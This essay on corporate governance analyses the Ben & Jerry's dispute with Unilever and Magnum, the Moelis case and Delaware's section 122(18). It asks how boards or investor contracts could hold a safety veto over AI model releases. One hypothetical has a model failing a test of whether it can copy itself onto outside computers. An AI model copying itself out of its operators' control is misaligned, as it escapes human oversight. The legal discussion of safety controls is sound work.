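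On December 6, 2025, Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum, and kept a stake of just under 20%. Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed. Within ten days it adopted new eligibility rules for the independent directors, including a nine-year limit that counted years already served and disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign a new code of conduct, which the plaintiffs say would have given Magnum control over the directors' personal phones. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

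### The ruling of August 2026

Unilever and Magnum asked the court to dismiss most of the case, arguing that the directors had no right to bring claims in the company's name. The directors replied that if only Unilever or a chief executive it had appointed could sue for Ben & Jerry's, the contract would be enforceable only when Unilever chose to sue itself.

Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled against them on August 21, 2026. The agreement's exhaustive list of the board's powers did not include suing on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, though he accepted that this limit was "in tension" with the board's authority over the mission. He dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, and made Magnum the main defendant, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*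 (Stempel, 2026) reported that the directors could still sue on their own behalf over the missed payments.

| Promise | What the plaintiffs say happened | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The board has primary responsibility for the social mission | Unilever blocked statements on Gaza and Trump | Dismissed |
| Nobody removes an independent director unless most of them ask | Magnum disqualified directors under new rules | Goes ahead |
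| $5 million for human rights groups | $2.5 million is unpaid | Goes ahead |
| $2 million a year for Palestinian almonds | Payments are missing | Goes ahead |

The judge ruled only that these plaintiffs could not sue on the company's behalf, and did not decide whether Unilever had silenced Ben & Jerry's. The directors' complaint about the result is fair, because a promise gives very little protection if only the party that made it can enforce it. But the lawyers who drafted the agreement could have prevented the problem by adding one sentence giving the board a right to sue.

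Ten days later Ben & Jerry's had three new independent directors, with experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). The plaintiffs had earlier accused Magnum of planning to choose the independent directors itself. Directors chosen by Magnum would have less reason to challenge it than directors chosen by their predecessors.

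The dispute continues outside that case. In July, the Foundation said it might not be able to keep operating without its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation in San Francisco. In September, Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported that Magnum had accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair.

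### Can a mission's guardians do too much?

Most critics of arrangements like Anthropic's trust expect the people in charge of the mission to do too little, but Fried and Reiter think these "mission guardians", as they call them, may also do too much. They worry most about guardians who choose their own successors and can override investors.

A company can reward managers for profit, but it has no similar way to measure and reward social benefit. If investors can't replace the guardians either, nothing corrects a guardian with poor judgment. Such a guardian might cost investors a great deal and also defeat the mission, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

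They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned. The directors had wanted to end certain sales, but they caused Unilever to make them permanent.

Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit directors nearly destroyed the company by dismissing Sam Altman in 2023. Some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing businesses. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk, because the Foundation still appoints the directors and can block releases.

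Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic less dangerous for investors because a large majority of shareholders could abolish its trust. Shareholders had apparently lost that power by October 2026, so outside investors seem to have less protection than the pair described in May.

Their evidence comes from only three companies. They leave out others controlled by mission-driven bodies, such as the drug company Novo Nordisk, because those missions seldom conflict sharply with investors' interests. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves very little to compare. They acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, perhaps indefinitely. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about twenty years, longer than OpenAI has existed, before it broke down.

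The harm to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. Its shares fell sharply in July 2021, but it published disappointing results around the same time, and the headline of the article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall blamed rising commodity prices. Another headline they cite linked the chief executive's departure to the arrival of an activist investor and to a "GSK debacle", a failed bid for part of a drug company. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of Unilever stock because of the boycott, but that was less than a thousandth of the company's value. The boycott clearly damaged Unilever, though probably by much less than the paper implies.

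It is also unclear whether the directors' action backfired. Zinger was already selling in the disputed territory, and he would probably have continued if the board had done nothing. By acting, the board lost its chance to let his licence lapse. But it obtained promises of about $25 million for human rights groups and Palestinian farmers, causes it cared about, though some remains unpaid.

The two sides also disagree about whether the 2021 decision was part of the mission. Fried and Reiter think it wasn't, because the mission priorities listed in 2000 were about matters such as sustainability, charity and genetically modified ingredients, and the company's articles called its mission "nonpartisan". The directors reply that Ben & Jerry's was campaigning against Cold War military spending in 1988. They add that a licensing agreement required the board's consent before anyone launched the brand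 in a country engaged in serious human rights abuses, and that Unilever at first supported their decision. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of these disputes.

In December 2025 the parent company, Magnum, used new eligibility rules to remove the Ben & Jerry's directors, whom Fried and Reiter describe as "fully insulated" from investors. If the court upholds those rules, the directors were much less secure than they appeared. If it rejects them, the directors may win a judgment only years after losing their seats.

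Fried and Reiter are still right that a vague mission gives its guardians a lot of freedom. A board created to keep AI safe might use its authority in disputes that investors never expected it to enter, such as those about military contracts or elections. They also point out that one cautious company may achieve little if competitors take up whatever it abandons. That limits what any guardian can do, but it limits a cautious chief executive just as much.

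### What a contract adds, and where this one failed

Plaintiffs who sue over a contract avoid many of the obstacles in a suit over directors' duties. The independent directors didn't have to own shares or overcome the business judgment rule, and they argued that New York law didn't require them to prove a financial loss. A court can also order a party to perform a contract. The board's first suit led to a settlement within six months, although the judge had refused an injunction.

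The board was most successful at enforcing specific promises. A judge doesn't need a view on the Middle East to determine whether Unilever paid $2 million for almonds. It is harder to determine what "primary responsibility" for a social mission includes, or when a refusal to fund a charity is unreasonable. The settlement left the second question open, and the arbitrator decided it in Unilever's favour.

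Divided control did even more damage. The board could object to a decision, but Unilever appointed the chief executive, who managed the staff and the website. When Stever cooperated with the board, Unilever could replace him after a consultation the board considered a sham. The parent company also controlled the Foundation's funding and claimed the power to rewrite the bylaws. Magnum used that power to get around a protection it could not remove directly, much as the private equity firm used a merger against Bruce DiDonato.

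Suppose a large technology company buys an AI developer and promises that an independent safety board must approve every new model. The board's members should sign the contract and have an express right to sue in their own names. They also need legal funding that the parent company can't cut off. The contract should treat any new eligibility rule that disqualifies a sitting member as a removal, and it should bind whoever owns the business next. It should also require the parent to send the board the test results and wait for the board's written approval before releasing a model.

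A board with those rights would be harder to push aside, so Fried and Reiter's worry about unaccountable guardians would apply to it more strongly. The contract could partly address that worry by limiting the board to defined safety tests, fixing its members' terms from the start and letting a neutral arbitrator remove anyone who used the veto for another purpose. Investors might still refuse to buy in, but they would at least know which decisions the board could block.

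## The Moelis case: contract rights for a chosen shareholder

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's relied on a contract that Unilever signed when it bought the company. A shareholder can also sign a contract with the company itself that gives them a veto over certain decisions, and Gad Weiss recommends this kind of veto to safety-minded shareholders. In February 2024 a Delaware judge held much of one such contract invalid, and within five months the state passed a law authorising contracts like it.

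### Eighteen approvals for one founder

Ken Moelis is the founder, chief executive and chairman of Moelis & Company, an investment bank. In April 2014, the day before its shares began trading, the company signed an agreement with him and three entities he controlled. The agreement barred the board from taking eighteen kinds of action without his prior written approval. These included borrowing more than $20 million, adopting a budget, paying most dividends, agreeing to a merger and removing senior officers, Moelis among them. He could also name candidates for a majority of the board's seats, and the directors had to recommend them to shareholders.

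At first Ken Moelis controlled about 97% of the votes and hardly needed his agreement with the company. He later sold stock, and his share of the votes fell to about 40%, but the agreement kept him in charge. He could keep his rights under it with roughly 7% of the class of shares that the public owned, if he met a few other conditions. In March 2023 a West Palm Beach, Florida, firefighters' pension fund that owned some of those shares sued to have the agreement declared invalid.

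### Why the Court of Chancery objected

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law puts the board in charge of a corporation unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Moelis's rights were in a separate contract. The company replied that every contract limits a board. For example, a company that promises to buy from only one supplier can't buy from another, and nobody thinks such a promise is illegal.

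Laster (2024) applied a two-step test in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. A judge first asks whether the contract is a commercial deal or part of how the company governs itself. A loan agreement that forbids dividends is commercial, because the ban only protects the loan. Moelis's agreement had no underlying deal to protect and the board couldn't end it, so its purpose was control. The judge then asks whether the contract takes away, "in a very substantial way", the directors' duty to use their own judgment. Moelis's agreement clearly did, because it required eighteen approvals covering almost everything a board does.

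The company pointed out that Moelis had never used his power to refuse. Laster thought this showed how well the power worked, because directors who expect a refusal may never make the proposal. He compared the approval rights to nuclear weapons, which can deter without being used.

He struck down the approval requirements and several of the terms about the board, but let Moelis keep the right to name candidates and have the company nominate them. He also noted that Moelis could have lawfully obtained most of the same rights through the charter, or even through a single "golden share" with special powers, and this difference matters because anyone can read a charter.

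Laster didn't decide whether a shorter list of approvals would have been lawful. A court might have upheld a single veto over dangerous AI models, but an investor who paid for one couldn't have been sure of that.

### Section 122(18) and the appeal

The legislature responded with section 122(18), which took effect on August 1, 2024. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 313*, a company can promise a current or future shareholder to take a particular action, not to take it, or to get someone's consent first. The charter doesn't have to mention the promise, but it is unenforceable if it contradicts the charter or would be illegal if written into the charter.

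The shareholder has to give something in return, and the board decides the minimum. Paying for new shares would be enough. Agreeing to drop a campaign might be too, so a shareholder in a listed AI company could offer to withdraw a safety proposal if the company promised outside testing.

The contract can apparently also require consent from someone other than the shareholder who signs it. The section refers to "persons or bodies" and gives directors and shareholders only as examples. An investment fund could therefore sign the contract and name an independent safety laboratory to give or refuse consent.

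The section covered older contracts but not lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision without ruling on whether the agreement had been lawful. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) explains that a contract term is void if the company could not have adopted it by any lawful means. If the company could have adopted it properly, for example in its charter, the term is only voidable, and a court can reject a challenge that comes too late. The pension fund sued nine years after the company signed the agreement, and the usual limit is three years.

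In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), Cooley expects the ruling to make it harder for shareholders to challenge a contract's terms. They can still challenge a particular use of the contract later. The same rule would protect the terms of a safety covenant (a binding promise about safety) from challenge once the covenant was three years old.

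### A sample safety covenant

Suppose a fund pays $10 million for a million shares in an AI startup, which is 5% of the company, and obtains these terms:

1. While the Fund owns at least 500,000 shares, the Company will not do any of the following without the Fund's written consent: give outsiders access to a model that has not passed every test in Schedule A, change the purpose in its charter, or weaken its safety policy.
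2. The Company will send the Fund each model's test results at least 30 days before release.
3. The Fund may ask the Court of Chancery to enforce these terms.

The company makes the promises, and not the board, because section 122(18) doesn't authorise contracts that bind directors as parties or penalise them.

The covenant applies to any model that "has not passed", so the company can't avoid it by skipping the tests. The promise about the safety policy is less precise. A court would probably agree that the company had weakened the policy if it replaced a fixed limit with a promise to use its judgment, but if it replaced one test with another, experts might disagree about which was stricter. A list of specific commitments that the company is not allowed to change would protect the Fund better.

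Now suppose the newest model fails a test of whether it can copy itself onto outside computers, and the company announces that it will release the model in two weeks. The Fund has to prove that it still owns enough shares, that the model failed and that the company plans to release it without consent. It doesn't have to show that any director was careless or had a conflict of interest, and the directors' honest belief that the model is safe is no defence. At a public benefit corporation (PBC), the Fund also wouldn't need to meet the ownership threshold for suits over balancing, because it would be suing over a contract.

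The Fund would ask for an injunction against the launch, since damages would be almost useless. If the model doubled the company's value, the Fund's shares would be worth $20 million, and the Fund would struggle to show a loss. Laster expected a court to enforce rights like those in Moelis's agreement by ordering the company to comply, because damages would be so hard to calculate. But courts don't grant injunctions automatically, and the Ben & Jerry's directors were refused one.

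The contract could set in advance a payment for each breach. But section 122(18), unlike Delaware's LLC law, leaves in place the ordinary contract rules on penalties, under which judges usually refuse to enforce a sum far larger than any likely loss.

A court also can't order a step that needs a shareholder vote if the shareholders haven't approved it. The court could stop the startup from changing its purpose. But if the startup had promised to add a safety clause to its charter and shareholders voted the clause down, the Fund could at most seek damages.

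### How the Fund could lose its veto

The covenant ends if the Fund sells more than half of its shares. The contract could let the Fund transfer its rights along with the shares, but only to institutions on an agreed list, so that a competitor couldn't buy the veto.

A minimum number of shares protects the Fund better than a minimum percentage, because each new funding round shrinks its percentage. But the minimum has to adjust if the company combines its shares. Otherwise, if the company turned every ten shares into one, the Fund would have 100,000 shares and would lose its veto without selling any. The covenant should also require the Fund's consent to a merger, because a buyer could acquire the startup for cash and leave the Fund with no shares.

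A later investor could pay to remove the covenant, for example by offering the startup $2 billion on that condition. The company and the Fund could agree to this without a vote of the other shareholders. The Fund could refuse, but it has its own investors to satisfy and might give up its veto for $50 million. A charity with a written safety purpose would be harder to buy off. The contract could also require a second institution to approve any waiver.

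A covenant can't contradict the charter, so the investors could try to defeat the covenant without the Fund's consent by amending the charter. Moelis's agreement prevented this by requiring his approval for every charter amendment. The Fund needs a narrower approval requirement that covers only amendments that would conflict with its rights.

### A veto in a special class of shares

The startup could instead put the veto in its charter, as a right of a special class of shares. Many venture capital investors already get vetoes this way, usually to protect their money.

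| | Contract under section 122(18) | Special class of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | The board and the investor | The board and shareholders, or the board alone if the charter already lets it design new preferred stock |
| Who can remove it | The board and the investor | Normally the board, the shareholders and the special class |
| Whether the public can read it | Often not, at a private company | Yes, because the charter is a public document |
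| If the company ignores it | The investor can seek an injunction or damages | A court can also declare the company's act invalid |

The special class usually gives stronger protection, because more people have to agree to remove it. But judges read these rights closely, as they did in a dispute at Aurion Biotech (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2026). Alcon, an investor that held much of one series of Aurion's preferred stock, opposed the company's plan to go public. The charter required Alcon's consent before Aurion "directly or indirectly" changed the number of shares it was authorised to issue.

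Aurion needed more shares to sell to the public. It combined its existing shares into fewer, which freed enough for the offering without changing the authorised number. In January 2025 the Court of Chancery held that this didn't require Alcon's consent, even though it had much the same effect as raising the authorised number.

Alcon also had a veto over charter amendments that harmed its preferred stock, but that didn't help either, because the charter converted the preferred stock into common stock when the company went public, before the new charter took effect. A safety veto attached to ordinary venture capital stock could disappear in the same way, just as the company began to answer to public investors. A separate class that can't be converted without its holder's consent, like Anthropic's Class T share, would avoid this problem.

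### Directors' duties and private motives

Section 122(18) doesn't release directors from their fiduciary duties, according to the official summary in the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024). They must consider those duties when they sign the contract and again when they decide whether to obey it. If they concluded that keeping the company's promise to withhold a model would bankrupt it, they might break the promise and let the company pay damages. A court could also set the contract aside if the directors breached their duties by signing it and the investor knowingly helped them.

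A PBC's directors could defend a safety covenant more easily than an ordinary corporation's directors could, because they could point to the company's mission as well as the money the covenant brought in. An ordinary board would have to explain why the investment was worth the restriction. That shouldn't be hard for a startup that needed the $10 million, but it would be harder for a rich company that gave a friendly shareholder a veto for a token payment.

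The holder of a veto may also use it selfishly. The Fund might block a launch to help a rival laboratory it partly owns, or demand cheap shares in return for its consent. Small shareholders generally owe other shareholders no fiduciary duty, so the others would have little recourse. The contract could let the Fund refuse only for reasons connected with the tests. That would discourage abuse, but the company could then challenge every refusal in court by disputing the Fund's motives.

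### The fight over the new law

More than fifty law professors opposed the bill in *Letter in Opposition to the Proposed Amendment to the DGCL* (Sanga, Rauterberg and Talley, 2024). Their main objection, quoted in *Proposed DGCL Amendments* (2024), was that boards could "unilaterally contract away their powers without any shareholder input." They also objected that the bill would let companies take disputes over these contracts out of Delaware's courts. Usha Rodrigues, a law professor who spoke against the bill at a senate hearing, called it "a radical change" (Lincoln Daily News, *Delaware law to allow big investors greater sway over US corporate*).

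Hamermesh (2024), another law professor, replied that Laster's decision had created doubts too widespread for judges to resolve one case at a time. According to *Soap Opera Summer* (2024), supporters believed the law had saved hundreds of existing agreements. But *Moelis and Private Equity in the Public Market* (Clayton, Shobe and Shobe) criticises the debate's claims about common practice because nobody backed them with data on who used such rights. Laster thought relatively few companies had agreements like Moelis's.

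The supporters' case is strongest for startups, where investors negotiate their terms and can refuse to invest. It is weaker for listed companies, where the board may give someone a veto after other shareholders have bought their stock. The critics are also right to worry about who will use the law. A founder could use section 122(18) to stop the board from delaying any launch by more than a month, and founders usually have more bargaining power than a small safety fund.

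### AI companies with similar contracts

The closest known arrangement is the contract between OpenAI's PBC and the OpenAI Foundation over safety decisions. The Foundation is also a shareholder, so section 122(18) appears to authorise such a contract. However, OpenAI accepted it under pressure from two attorneys general, a kind of pressure no ordinary investor could apply. Startups seldom publish their agreements with investors, so other companies may have made similar promises in private.
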